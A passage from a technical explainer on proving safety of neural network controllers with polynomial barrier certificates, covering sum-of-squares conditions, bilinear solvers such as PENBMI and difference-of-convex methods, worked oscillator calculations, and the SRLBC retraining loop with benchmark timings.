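In general, Yang and colleagues write the region as g(x) ≤ γ, where g is the polynomial that defines the initial set. For the oscillator this is

(x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂² ≤ γ.

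The paper calls γ the radius, but in this formula it is the radius squared, so the required value is 1.1² = 1.21. No controller could bring γ above about 2.86, because at that value the starting disc touches the unsafe disc.

The same technique is common in stability analysis. In *Ask the Experts*, Packard, Topcu and colleagues (2010) explain how to estimate a region of attraction, the set of states from which a system settles to an equilibrium. They fix a polynomial h, called a shape function, and increase β for as long as they can prove that the set h ≤ β lies inside the region of attraction. The analyst chooses h, which can reflect the directions in the state space that matter most. A lane-keeping engineer who cares more about the offset than the heading would choose a box that is long in the offset direction and short in the heading direction.

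### The three conditions as sums of squares

The certificate is a polynomial of a chosen degree with unknown coefficients. A quadratic in two variables has six coefficients, and a quadratic in twelve variables has 91. The task is to maximise γ over these coefficients, subject to the three barrier conditions. The first condition now has to hold wherever g ≤ γ, and the derivative condition has to hold for every ε between −μ and μ.

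For the solver, each condition becomes an expression that has to be a sum of squares. Let q = 1 − (x₁ + 1)² − (x₂ + 1)², which is nonnegative exactly on the unsafe disc. The expressions are

1. B − σ·(γ − g)
2. Ḃ − λ·B − φ₁·(9 − x₁²) − φ₂·(9 − x₂²) − ν·(ε + μ)(μ − ε) − ε₁
3. −B − κ·q − ε₂

and σ, φ₁, φ₂, ν and κ must themselves be sums of squares. Control engineers call this use of multipliers the generalised S-procedure. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, use it in the same way to turn statements about sets into sum-of-squares constraints.

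The multiplier σ confines the first condition to the starting disc, and κ confines the third to the unsafe disc.

The second expression uses two multipliers, φ₁ and φ₂, for the domain, because the domain is a square defined by two inequalities, 9 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 9 − x₂² ≥ 0. As before, λ can take either sign. The error ε is a third variable alongside x₁ and x₂, and ν restricts the condition to the permitted interval of errors, just as φ₁ and φ₂ restrict it to the square.

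This treatment of the error is not conservative at any single state. With x fixed, Ḃ has the form a + bε, where a is its value without the error and b = ∂B/∂x₂. For a positive constant ν, a + bε − ν(μ² − ε²) is a quadratic in ε, and it is nonnegative everywhere if b² ≤ 4ν(a − νμ²). The best choice, ν = a/(2μ²), turns this into |b|·μ ≤ a, which means that Ḃ is nonnegative at both ends of the interval, and no weaker condition would suffice. Over the whole domain the treatment can be conservative, because the ideal ν changes from state to state and the solver has to approximate it with a polynomial of limited degree.

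The extra variable ε makes the matrices larger. If the second expression has degree four, its Gram matrix has 10 rows with ε and 6 without it. Since Ḃ is linear in ε in this example, it is positive on the whole interval if it is positive at ε = −μ and ε = μ. We could therefore write the second condition once for each endpoint and drop both ε and ν. This works whenever the control input enters the plant linearly, but the number of copies doubles with each additional input.

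The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ make the inequalities strict and are unrelated to the error ε. In exact arithmetic their size doesn't matter, because multiplying B and all the multipliers except λ by 100 gives another solution with constants 100 times larger. Their presence does constrain λ, however. The printed cubic is zero at the origin, so when ε = 0 the origin is an equilibrium and Ḃ is zero there. If B is positive at the origin, the second expression can be nonnegative there only if λ is negative.

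In their work on regions of attraction in *Quasiconvex Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Seiler and Balas enforce strictness with 10⁻⁶·(x₁² + x₂²) instead of a constant. Their condition has to hold arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and this term shrinks to zero there.

### Two products of unknowns

The problem is not an LMI because the first expression contains the product σγ and the second contains the product λB. If B and λ are both quadratics in two variables, each has six coefficients, and the second expression contains all 36 products of a coefficient of B with a coefficient of λ.

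The product σ·γ is the easier one to remove, because γ is a single number. Once γ is fixed, the first expression is linear in the remaining unknowns. A solution for one value of γ also works for every smaller value, because lowering γ by δ adds σ·δ to the first expression, and σ·δ is a sum of squares. The feasible values therefore have no gaps, so bisection can find the largest. Each step tests the midpoint of the current interval, starting with 0 to 2.86, and keeps the upper half if a solution exists or the lower half if not. After 15 steps the interval is shorter than 0.0001.

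Seiler and Balas prove that this procedure finds the global optimum for a class of problems. In these problems, the only product of unknowns is between the scalar being optimised and a polynomial that must be a sum of squares. All other unknowns enter linearly. These problems are quasiconvex, meaning that for any target value, the solutions that reach it form a convex set. Each bisection step is therefore an ordinary LMI whose feasibility can be decided.

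The oscillator problem meets these requirements only if λ is fixed too. At γ = 1 the problem still contains the product λ·B, so each test is a BMI, and a local solver may fail to find a solution even when one exists. Fixing λ makes every test an LMI, and bisection then returns the best γ for that λ, though another λ might allow a larger γ. Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that the certificates themselves form a non-convex set, because the derivative condition applies only where B = 0 and that set of states changes with B. The difficulty therefore does not come from sums of squares as such.

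Even bisection is unnecessary for a quadratic certificate and a disc. B and g are then both quadratic, so a constant σ is enough by the S-lemma. We can multiply B by any positive number, so we scale it to make σ = 1. The first expression becomes B + g − γ, which is linear in both B and γ, and the product λ·B is then the only real obstacle in this example.

Yang and colleagues use neither shortcut. They pass the whole problem, with both products, to PENBMI, a solver for bilinear problems.

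### The first certificate

For the first trained network, the solver returned γ = 0.8132 and

B₀ = 11.716 + 22.8064x₁ + 21.5368x₂ − 4.5273x₁² + 13.8084x₁x₂ + 3.0453x₂².

The disc has a radius of 0.90 instead of the required 1.1, and about two thirds of the required area. The proof therefore does not cover the whole initial set.

A reader can check the printed figures with a calculator. The calculations in the rest of this section are not in the paper, and they take the cubic and the bound of 0.05 as given.

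With κ = 12.8, the polynomial −B₀ − κ·q is a quadratic with a minimum of about 0.015. It is therefore positive everywhere, so B₀ is negative on the whole unsafe disc. The margin is thin, because the curve B₀ = 0 passes less than 0.001 from the disc near (−0.23, −0.37).

On the other side, the curve passes just below the starting disc. With σ = 21.3, the first expression is nonnegative for γ up to 0.8113, and no other σ allows a larger γ. The published value of 0.8132 is slightly too large, so B₀ is negative, as low as −0.04, in a sliver about 0.001 wide at the bottom of the disc. Rounding in the printed coefficients is too small to explain this, and the solver's numerical tolerance is a likely cause. Reducing γ to 0.811 satisfies the condition.

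The derivative condition is the one that involves the controller. Take the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis. Setting x₁ = 0 leaves 11.716 + 21.5368x₂ + 3.0453x₂² = 0, whose only root in the domain is x₂ = −0.594. At (0, −0.594) the two slopes of B₀ are

∂B₀/∂x₁ = 22.8064 + 13.8084·(−0.594) ≈ 14.61

∂B₀/∂x₂ = 21.5368 + 6.0906·(−0.594) ≈ 17.92.

The weight moves with ẋ₁ = x₂ = −0.594. The spring force is zero at x₁ = 0, friction contributes +0.594 and the cubic −0.003, so ẋ₂ ≈ 0.591 + ε. Hence

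Ḃ₀ ≈ 14.61·(−0.594) + 17.92·(0.591 + ε) ≈ 1.92 + 17.92ε.

For ε between −0.05 and 0.05, this is 1.92 ± 0.90. It never falls below about 1.0, so the condition holds at this point by a comfortable margin.

### How much error the certificate can absorb

From the same line, Ḃ₀ reaches zero at ε = −1.92/17.92 ≈ −0.107, so B₀ cannot be a certificate for any band that extends more than 0.107 on either side of the cubic. Repeating the calculation at other points on the curve gives the following values.

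| x₁ | x₂ on the curve B₀ = 0 | Ḃ₀ without error | ∂B₀/∂x₂ | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.397 | 2.10 | 16.4 | 0.128 |
| 0 | −0.594 | 1.92 | 17.9 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | −0.755 | 2.42 | 20.4 | 0.119 |
| 0.7 | −0.894 | 2.83 | 25.8 | 0.110 |
| 1 | −0.922 | 4.45 | 29.7 | 0.150 |
| 2 | −0.842 | 72.2 | 44.0 | 1.64 |

The tolerance along the curve is smallest close to the vertical axis, where it is about 0.107. The certificate therefore holds even with roughly twice the published error.

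B₀ can tolerate only an error far smaller than the Bernstein formula's error bound for a cubic, which is at least 2.9. With μ = 2.9, Ḃ₀ at (0, −0.594) could be as low as 1.92 − 52 ≈ −50. Reducing the bound to 0.107 would require a Bernstein polynomial of degree about 2,300 in each variable.

A different certificate would not help either, because a band that wide contains controllers that are unsafe. Suppose the error can be anything between −0.9 and 0.9, and the weight is released at (1.5, −0.9), which lies inside the disc for γ = 0.8132. An error that varies between about −0.9 and −0.1 can cancel the other forces and hold the velocity at −0.9. The weight then drifts left and enters the unsafe disc just past x₁ = 0, so no function can certify that starting disc once μ reaches 0.9. With μ = 2.9, the error can first push a weight at rest at (1.5, 0) to the same velocity, so no starting disc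 around that point is safe, however small. The proof therefore depends on a much tighter error bound than the one the formula gives.

### What "maximal" means

Yang and colleagues call the disc a maximal safe initial region. It is the largest disc their solver found within several limits they set beforehand, and each limit can make the disc smaller than the set of states that are actually safe.

One limit is the disc's shape, because it has to stay centred on (1.5, 0) and stops growing as soon as it touches the curve B₀ = 0. The certificate proves that every state in the domain with B₀ ≥ 0 is a safe starting state, including those outside the disc. The first condition holds on that set by definition, and the other two do not depend on the initial set. The set has an area of about 14.7, compared with 2.6 for the disc. It contains about 95% of the required starting disc, and the missing 5%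 is a strip along the bottom edge. An engineer who needs to know where the system may safely start should use B₀ ≥ 0 rather than γ.

The degree of the certificate is a second limit. Packard and colleagues illustrate its effect with the textbook Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, which has a bounded region of attraction around the origin. Seiler and Balas study the same system, and both groups start from the quadratic function V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², which they obtain from the linearised equations. They prove that every state with V ≤ 2.3 returns to the origin. The largest disc inside that ellipse has a squared radius of 1.27. When Packard and colleagues searched over polynomials of degree six, the proven disc grew to a squared radius of 2.32 after 30 rounds, and the estimate filled almost the entire region of attraction. Part of the gain came from adjusting the function during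 the search, since they had kept the quadratic fixed.

The cap on the multipliers' degrees also matters. Yang and colleagues note that the optimum of the sum-of-squares problem is only a lower bound on the optimum of the original problem, and that the gap shrinks as these degrees rise.

Finally, Packard and colleagues describe PENBMI as a local solver, so it may not find the best solution even to the problem it is given.

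In this example at least one of the last two limits had a visible effect, because a better quadratic certificate exists for the same cubic and the same error. Take

B = 11 + 23x₁ + 20x₂ − 3x₁² + 14x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

With σ = 18.6 the first expression is nonnegative for every γ up to 0.986. With κ = 12.2 the polynomial −B − κ·q is never less than 0.25, so B is negative on the unsafe disc. Evaluating Ḃ along the curve B = 0 shows that the derivative condition holds for errors up to about 0.062 and is tightest near x₁ = 0.7. So B covers a disc with γ = 0.98, a fifth larger in area than the published "maximal" one. B tolerates less error than B₀, but B₀ leaves half of its tolerance unused, and a certificate that uses more of it can cover more starting states. It is unclear from these figures whether PENBMI missed this solution or it could not be proved with the chosen multipliers.

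The truly safe states extend further still. Yang and colleagues write that the first controller "can not be safe for whole initial set", but they had shown only that their search found no certificate for it. One can test the claim by simulating the worst case. While x₂ is negative, the weight moves left, and the lower its path, the closer it comes to the unsafe disc. A constant error of −0.05 gives the lowest path that the band allows. The lowest path from the required starting disc just touches that disc's edge near (1.22, −1.06). Integrated numerically from there, the path goes through (0, −0.58) and (−0.2, −0.36) and passes about 0.025 from the unsafe disc. All other paths from the starting disc stay above this one until the weight stops and turns back.

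This kind of simulation relies on the system having only two variables, which lets one path bound all the others, and it has small numerical errors. But it strongly suggests that every controller within 0.05 of the first cubic already keeps the system safe from every starting point in the required disc (γ = 1.21), although the solver could certify only γ = 0.8132.

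## Ways of solving the bilinear problem

For the oscillator, PENBMI returned a starting disc with γ = 0.8132, although a quadratic certificate exists for γ = 0.98. Such a shortfall is hard to rule out because solving BMIs is NP-hard. Some methods work on the full problem but may stop at a local optimum. Others restrict the problem to make it convex, which excludes some certificates.

### Why products of unknowns are hard

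Products of unknowns can encode yes-or-no choices. Suppose two unknowns y and z must be equal, lie between 0 and 1, and satisfy yz − y ≥ 0. Then y² ≥ y, which leaves only y = 0 and y = 1. With n such pairs, a BMI can express whether n whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, where yᵢ = 1 puts the i-th number in the first group. This problem is NP-hard, and its candidate solutions are 2ⁿ isolated points.

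Toker and Özbay proved in a 1995 paper that BMIs are NP-hard, according to Doelman and Verhaegen's *Sequential Convex Relaxation for Robust Static Output Feedback Structured Control* (2017). This is a worst-case result, so a particular barrier problem may still be easy.

A problem with two unknowns shows what solvers tend to return. Let a be a coefficient of the certificate and s a coefficient of a multiplier, and maximise a + s subject to

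a·s ≤ 1, 0 ≤ a ≤ 4, 0 ≤ s ≤ 2.

The best candidates lie on the curve a·s = 1, where the objective equals a + 1/a. It is 4.25 at a = 4, falls to 2 at a = 1, and rises again to 2.5 at a = ½, where s reaches its limit. The global optimum is (4, ¼), but (½, 2) is a local optimum because every permitted point near it has a lower value. A solver that only makes small improvements will stay at (½, 2) if it gets there.

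The point (1, 1) is the worst on the curve, yet a solver can stop there too. A step of length h along the curve changes the objective by only about h², so the first derivatives give no direction of improvement. Points that pass this first-derivative test are called KKT points, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. In well-behaved problems every local optimum is a KKT point, but (1, 1) shows that a KKT point need not be a local optimum. Most guarantees for BMI solvers concern KKT points.

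### PENBMI: a penalty that tightens

Kočvara, Leibfritz and colleagues (2005), in *A Nonlinear SDP Algorithm for Static Output Feedback Problems in COMPleib*, describe PENBMI as the first general-purpose code for BMIs that they know of. It lets the unknowns violate the constraints at first and penalizes violations more and more heavily.

Write a constraint as c ≤ 0, so that a positive c measures the violation. In the example, c = a·s − 1. PENBMI replaces c with

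φ(c) = p·c/(p − c),

where p is a positive number. For c below p, the two have the same sign, so the constraint itself does not change. But φ grows without limit as c approaches p. With p = 1, a violation of 0.5 costs 1 and a violation of 0.9 costs 9. For a matrix constraint, the formula acts on the eigenvalues. Each round then has three steps:

1. Minimise the objective plus U·φ(c) over all the unknowns at once, with the weight U held fixed.
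2. Multiply U by the slope of φ, which is p²/(p − c)². The weight rises if the current point violates the constraint and falls if there is room to spare.
3. Reduce p, so that the next round tolerates less violation.

Textbooks call U a Lagrange multiplier, but it has nothing to do with the multiplier polynomials in the barrier conditions.

The first step uses Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to the function and moves to the quadratic's minimum. In a bilinear problem the function can curve downwards in some directions, and then the quadratic has no minimum. PENBMI adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the matrix of second derivatives, increasing it until the quadratic has a minimum.

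*PENNON* (Kočvara and Stingl, 2015) does not require the user to supply a starting point. It sets every unknown to zero and chooses an initial penalty parameter p larger than the constraint violation at that point. If p stops shrinking properly before the solver finds a feasible point, the solver restarts with different weights.

Kočvara and Stingl prove that the method converges to a local optimum if it starts close enough and the optimum meets several regularity conditions. For starting points farther away, Kočvara and colleagues cite a proof that any point where the iterates accumulate is a KKT point, again under assumptions. Neither theorem guarantees that the solver will find a certificate when one exists. The company NAG describes a solver of the same type as converging to a local solution, which is global if the problem is convex.

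Kočvara and colleagues tested PENBMI on a library of 124 control problems, where the task is to choose a feedback matrix that stabilises a linear system. For one of their two performance measures, they list solutions to 47 problems, nine of them at reduced precision. The solver failed on 22 small and medium problems because the matrix of second derivatives was ill-conditioned, so small rounding errors caused large errors in the solver's steps. It ran out of time or memory on some of the largest problems.

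### Fixing the multiplier in advance

If λ is a constant chosen beforehand, the derivative condition becomes

Ḃ ≥ λB at every state in the domain,

and the search for B is an LMI. Along a trajectory, B is then at least e^(λt) times its starting value, so it cannot go from nonnegative to negative. Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, call this the exponential condition. They recommend a negative λ, which lets B shrink towards zero, and argue that this is less conservative than λ = 0, where B may never decrease.

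That is true where B is positive. Where B is negative, a negative λ forces B to increase, while λ = 0 does not. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring follows ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, and its trajectories are circles around the origin. Its state starts within distance 1 of the origin, the unsafe set begins at distance 2, and the domain extends to distance 3. B = 2 − x₁² − x₂² is constant on every circle, so it is a certificate with λ = 0. No certificate exists with a negative λ, because on a circle inside the unsafe set B would have to increase the whole way round and still return to its starting value. An engineer therefore has to try several values of λ, including zero.

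Some certificates fail for every constant λ, including the published certificate B₀ for the oscillator. The equilibrium at the origin, where B₀ is positive, again rules out a positive λ. At (−1, −1), the centre of the unsafe disc, B₀ = −20.3 and Ḃ₀ = −15.3, which requires λ ≥ 0.75. No constant meets both conditions, so B₀ needs a multiplier that varies with the state.

An example from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Invariant Barrier Certificates via Difference-of-Convex Programming*, is simple enough to show such a multiplier. The system is

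ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁x₂ − ½x₂² + 0.1,

with a starting disc of radius 1 around (0, 2) and the unsafe set x₂ ≤ −1. On the line x₂ = 0 the second equation gives ẋ₂ = 0.1, so B = x₂ is a certificate. With λ = x₁ − ½x₂, the expression Ḃ − λB is exactly 0.1. With a constant λ, the term x₁x₂ remains and makes the expression negative somewhere in the plane.

Fixing this λ in advance makes the search for B an LMI, but there is no general method for choosing it. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) widens the choice with a general family of conditions that keep the problem convex. It also shows how to combine two functions into one certificate when neither would be enough alone.

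The convex search needs no starting point, and in exact arithmetic it finds the best B for the chosen λ and degrees.

### Alternating between the certificate and the multipliers

One can improve the first guess for λ by solving an LMI for B with λ fixed, then solving another for the multipliers with that B fixed, and repeating. If each step maximises the same quantity, such as the size of the starting region, that quantity never decreases, because the previous solution remains feasible. Prajna and Jadbabaie used this procedure to extend their proof to larger disturbances.

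Alternation works best from a solution that is already feasible. Doelman and Verhaegen mention it as a way to improve a controller once such a solution is known. Finding a feasible solution can be harder than improving one. Mukhin (2025) notes in *Synthesis of static output feedback control laws* that if an iterative method for BMIs fails from one set of initial values, repeating it from others does not guarantee success.

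The procedure can also stall far from any optimum. In the two-unknown example, if s is fixed at ½, the largest permitted a is 2. With a fixed at 2, the largest permitted s is again ½, so alternation stops with the objective at 2.5. Moving along the curve to (4, ¼) would raise the objective to 4.25, but that requires changing both unknowns at once. Alternation stops in the same way at every point on the curve, including those that are not KKT points.

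Zhang, Yang and colleagues also split the problem into two successive optimisations in *Safety verification of nonlinear hybrid systems based on bilinear programming*. They certify positivity with products of the constraints instead of sums of squares, which leads to linear programs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues instead obtain a candidate B from a learned model and keep only the second half of the alternation, the search for multipliers, which is then a single convex test.

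### Chen and colleagues: a formula for every step

PENBMI's first step takes a lot of computation because it updates all the unknowns at once. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Approach for Solving the BMI Problem in Barrier Certificates Generation*, keep the penalty and the weights but update the unknowns in blocks.

Let u contain the coefficients of B and the other unknowns that never multiply each other, let v contain the coefficients of the multipliers that multiply B, and let M(u, v) be the matrix that must be positive semidefinite. Chen and colleagues look for the smallest t for which M(u, v) + t·I is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. A solution with t ≤ 0 solves the BMI. They also introduce a matrix Z, which must be positive semidefinite, and penalise any difference between Z and M(u, v) + t·I.

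The penalty has degree four in all the unknowns together but is quadratic in each block, so setting the gradient to zero gives a formula for every update. The new t comes from an average over the diagonal, and u and v each come from solving a system of linear equations. For Z, the computer finds the eigenvalues of a matrix and replaces the negative ones with zero. The discarded part, suitably scaled, becomes the new weight matrix.

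If T is the largest of the three sizes involved (the length of u, the length of v and the number of rows of M), one round of the new method takes on the order of T³ operations, compared with T⁴ for PENBMI. In Chen and colleagues' example, a three-variable Lorenz system, the matrix has 78 rows and 396 unknowns. Their formulas then give about 1.2 billion operations per round for PENBMI and at most 63 million for the new method, ignoring constant factors. The new method found a certificate of degree four for this system, while PENBMI found none below degree six.

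They compared three solvers on 12 continuous and 7 hybrid systems, allowing certificates of degree up to six:

| Solver | Problem it solves | Systems solved, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | BMI | 17 |
| PENBMI | BMI | 13 |
| SOSTOOLS | LMI with fixed multipliers | 9 |

On the 11 systems that both BMI solvers handled, the new solver needed 3.4 times as many rounds but took only 27% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried several multipliers for SOSTOOLS, including 0, ±1 and polynomials with random coefficients. SOSTOOLS was the fastest on almost every system it solved.

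The new solver starts from random values of u and v, and Chen and colleagues write that neither it nor PENBMI is guaranteed to converge. PENBMI solved two systems on which the new solver failed. The new solver stops when t or Z changes by less than about 10⁻⁶ between rounds. At that point, M(u, v) + t·I may still differ slightly from Z and have a small negative eigenvalue, so the certificate needs a separate check.

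### Difference-of-convex programming

Wang and colleagues change all the unknowns together and still solve only convex problems. Their method rests on an identity, which for two unknowns is

a·s = ¼(a + s)² − ¼(a − s)².

The product a·s equals ¼(a + s)² − ¼(a − s)². The first square is convex and causes no difficulty in the constraint a·s ≤ 1, but the minus sign before the second makes the constraint non-convex. At each round, the method replaces (a − s)² with its tangent at the current point. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so every point that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies a·s ≤ 1.

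Start at (2, ½), where alternation was stuck. The tangent turns the constraint into

(a + s)² ≤ 1.75 + 3(a − s),

and the largest a + s is now 3.5, at (3.5, 0). The next two rounds give (4, 0.246) and (4, 0.250), which is the global optimum to three decimals. This calculation leaves out a small term that Wang and colleagues add to discourage long steps. From (1, 1), however, the tangent is flat and the constraint becomes a + s ≤ 2, so the method makes no progress. From (½, 2) it also stays where it is.

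For a matrix constraint, Wang and colleagues arrange the coefficients of all the products in one large symmetric matrix and separate its positive eigenvalues from its negative ones. Tran Dinh, Gumussoy and colleagues had used the same idea for BMIs of a more special form in *Combining Convex-Concave Decompositions and Linearization Approaches for solving BMIs* (2011). Each round solves an LMI whose number of rows can grow by a factor of one plus the number of unknowns. For the Lorenz problem above, that would turn 78 rows into about 31,000, although most entries would be zero.

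The search starts from a point found by fixing the multipliers at constants and solving an LMI. Wang and colleagues also use the number t, and any choice of unknowns is feasible when t is large enough, so a feasible starting point always exists. Every later point is also feasible, and the search can stop as soon as t reaches zero. If the problem has finitely many KKT points, the iterates converge to one of them. Wang and colleagues note that neither alternation nor Chen and colleagues' method has a comparable convergence result.

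They add branch and bound to get past poor KKT points. Whenever a search fails, the algorithm halves the region of certificate coefficients it was searching and searches each half. They prove that it eventually finds a certificate of the chosen form if the pieces become small enough, the multipliers have high enough degree, and there is a certificate of that form that remains valid when its coefficients change slightly. The number of pieces can grow exponentially. For a quadratic in twelve variables, halving the range of each of the 91 coefficients once gives 2⁹¹ pieces, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷.

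Wang and colleagues also use a weaker barrier condition, which more functions satisfy. In the sign convention used here, Ḃ may be zero where B = 0, but then the second derivative of B along the motion must be nonnegative. If that is also zero, the third must be nonnegative, and so on up to a computable order. Checking these higher derivatives fixes the flaw that Prajna's example B = −x³ exposed. With ẋ = 1, the first two derivatives of B are zero at x = 0, but the third is −6, so the function fails the test.

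In 2025, Wang, Chen, Lin and Ding applied difference-of-convex programming to neural certificates, in which B is itself a neural network.

### How a smaller search can win

Wang and colleagues tested their method, without branch and bound, on 24 systems. They compared it with SOSTOOLS, using Prajna and Jadbabaie's original convex condition, and with PENLAB, a free solver that works on the BMI directly and is described in *PENLAB* (Fiala, Kočvara and Stingl, 2013). They checked every returned function with exact algebra and a logic solver. Their difference-of-convex method produced valid certificates for 20 systems, SOSTOOLS for 11 and PENLAB for 9. For three systems with seven to twelve variables, the check was inconclusive for every method's result.

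On four systems the convex search succeeded and PENLAB did not, although PENLAB had the larger problem to search:

| System | Difference-of-convex | PENLAB | SOSTOOLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| lyapunov | valid, 1.25 s | invalid, 56.98 s | valid, 0.35 s |
| arch1 | valid, 0.01 s | invalid, 33.76 s | valid, 0.31 s |
| arch4 | valid, 0.09 s | invalid, 0.49 s | valid, 0.06 s |
| barr-cert2 | valid, 1.57 s | invalid, 1.16 s | valid, 0.15 s |

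Any B that works with a fixed λ also solves the BMI, since λ is free to take that value. A solver that found global optima would therefore always do at least as well as the convex search. A local solver can do worse, because it may never reach the region where λ has the right value. In the two-unknown example, fixing s = ¼ leaves a problem in a alone, whose answer, a = 4, is the global optimum. A local search over both unknowns started near (½, 2) ends at 2.5. Numerical trouble could also explain why a local solver does worse, given how often ill-conditioning made PENBMI fail on the control problems. The published results do not distinguish between these two causes.

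This happened with PENLAB and not with PENBMI. In Chen and colleagues' tests, PENBMI solved all nine systems that SOSTOOLS solved, and four more. Chen and colleagues counted every case in which a solver returned a feasible solution, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only certificates that passed their check. The two BMI methods also have not been compared directly, because Wang and colleagues could not obtain Chen and colleagues' code.

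Starting the bilinear search from a convex solution avoids the problem. For 6 of the 20 systems that Wang and colleagues verified, the starting point was already a valid certificate. SOSTOOLS had failed on two of those six, which suggests that a different constant multiplier was enough to find a certificate for them.

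## Twelve test systems: retraining the controller, and how cost grows with dimension

For the first oscillator network, the solver certified a disc with γ = 0.8132, short of the required 1.21. When the certified disc is too small, Yang and colleagues' tool, SRLBC, adjusts the certificate until it covers the whole starting disc, retrains the network to suit the adjusted certificate, and verifies again. They ran this loop on the oscillator, on 12 benchmark systems with two to nine variables, and on a 12-variable quadcopter model.

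### Adjusting the certificate

The certificate B₀ is negative on a strip along the bottom of the required disc. SRLBC looks for new coefficients b̂ that remove this fault while staying as close as possible to the old ones, b*:

minimise ‖b̂ − b*‖², subject to B ≥ 0 on the initial set and B < 0 on the unsafe set.

This problem omits the derivative condition, which removes the troublesome product λ·B. To get a finite list of constraints, the tool lays a mesh over both sets, with a spacing of 0.05 for example, and imposes the inequalities at the mesh points with a margin to cover the states in between. B is linear in its coefficients at any given state, so each mesh point contributes one linear inequality. The result is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. For the oscillator, it has six unknowns and about 2,800 inequalities.

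Yang and colleagues print the adjusted polynomial:

B̂₀ = 10.5590 + 22.9401x₁ + 18.2448x₂ − 0.8954x₁² + 14.4971x₁x₂ + 1.1060x₂².

A check of these figures shows that B̂₀ only narrowly separates the two discs. It falls to less than 0.001 at the edge of the starting disc, near (1.36, −1.09), and rises to −0.01 at the edge of the unsafe disc. At a spacing of 0.05, the paper's formula would require a margin of about 5.9 on the starting disc, so the printed polynomial cannot have come from that formula. This does not affect the final proof, because B̂₀ is used only to guide the training.

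The mesh would be a problem in higher dimensions. In twelve variables, a box with sides of length 1 has 21¹² mesh points at this spacing, or about 7 × 10¹⁵. Both sets are fixed at this stage, so sums of squares could instead express the two inequalities as LMIs, without any mesh.

### Penalising the wrong sign

B̂₀ is not a certificate for the first controller. At (0.75, −0.97), on the curve B̂₀ = 0, the printed cubic gives a Lie derivative of 0.55, and an error of −0.05 lowers it to −0.80. The condition also fails in the far corner of the domain, near (−2.2, −2.7), where B̂₀ is positive again and the derivative is about −0.3 even without any error.

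SRLBC therefore retrains the network. It uses an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks side by side. One of them, the actor, is the controller. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given control input in a given state, and the training shifts the actor towards inputs with higher estimates. In the first round the reward at each time step is the distance from the state to the unsafe set. Later rounds subtract a penalty,

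min(|Ḃ|, size of the domain),

whenever |B| < 0.1 and Ḃ ≤ 0. In other words, the controller loses reward if the simulated system is close to the boundary B = 0 and is not moving towards positive B. The cap keeps a single bad state from swamping the rest of the reward.

The controller can correct the sign because Ḃ depends on its output. At (0.75, −0.97) the slope ∂B̂₀/∂x₂ is about 27, so increasing the input by 0.03 raises Ḃ by 0.8, which is just enough to satisfy the condition for every error up to 0.05.

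However, the penalty is weaker than the condition that the verifier has to prove. It uses the network's own output, with no allowance for the abstraction error. Near (0.75, −0.97), the first network is penalised only if its output is more than 0.02 below the cubic, whereas the verifier requires the cubic itself to give a Lie derivative of at least 1.35. The penalised strip is also only about 0.007 wide there. Simulated runs from the starting disc do not visit the far corner, so the penalty cannot act there. A larger penalty zone, or a reward that requires a positive margin for Ḃ, would match the verifier's condition more closely. Yang and colleagues do not report runs without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

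### The second oscillator certificate

One retraining was enough for the oscillator. The solver returned γ = 1.2201, just above the required 1.21, with the certificate

B₁ = 10.3661 + 22.6569x₁ + 17.7852x₂ − 0.9037x₁² + 14.1832x₁x₂ + 0.9471x₂².

The certified disc has a radius of 1.1046, compared with the required 1.1. B₁ is very similar to B̂₀, the polynomial that guided the training. The curves B̂₀ = 0 and B₁ = 0 cross the vertical axis at −0.601 and −0.602.

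A reader can check two of the three conditions from the printed figures, and both hold. B₁ is at least 0.02 on the disc with γ = 1.2201 and at most −0.016 on the unsafe disc, although the curve B₁ = 0 passes within 0.001 of the unsafe disc. The derivative condition depends on the retrained controller, and Yang and colleagues print neither its polynomial nor its error bound. With the first controller's cubic and an error of 0.05, B₁ would fail this condition, because near x₁ = 0.75 the condition holds only for errors up to about 0.02. The new proof therefore depends on a change in the controller that a reader cannot check.

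The earlier simulation of this example suggested that the first controller was already safe from every point in the starting disc. If so, retraining made the controller easier to certify but no safer. This is still useful to an engineer who needs a proof and is free to change the network.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, and a failed round does not show whether the controller or the search is at fault. Yang and colleagues suggest raising the degrees of the multipliers after a failure. In their experiments the loop never needed more than three rounds, and for most systems the first controller was already nearly good enough.

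### The benchmark

The 12 test systems have polynomial plants of degree two or three. The controllers are deeper than the oscillator's, with four hidden layers of 20 units for the two-variable systems and five hidden layers of 30 sigmoid units for the others. Yang and colleagues compare SRLBC with nncontroller, a tool that Zhao, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). Times are in seconds, and a dash means that nncontroller found no safe controller within 10,000 seconds.

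| System | Variables | Degree of B | SRLBC | nncontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 2 | 54.77 | 20.52 |
| C2 | 2 | 2 | 37.54 | 8.46 |
| C3 | 2 | 2 | 35.99 | 6.77 |
| C4 | 2 | 4 | 38.68 | 6.88 |
| C5 | 3 | 2 | 56.21 | 32.19 |
| C6 | 4 | 2 | 45.54 | 78.52 |
| C7 | 4 | 4 | 40.82 | 184.85 |
| C8 | 5 | 2 | 423.11 | 2,217.41 |
| C9 | 6 | 2 | 383.26 | – |
| C10 | 6 | 4 | 942.74 | – |
| C11 | 7 | 2 | 1,829.46 | – |
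| C12 | 9 | 2 | 6,208.79 | – |

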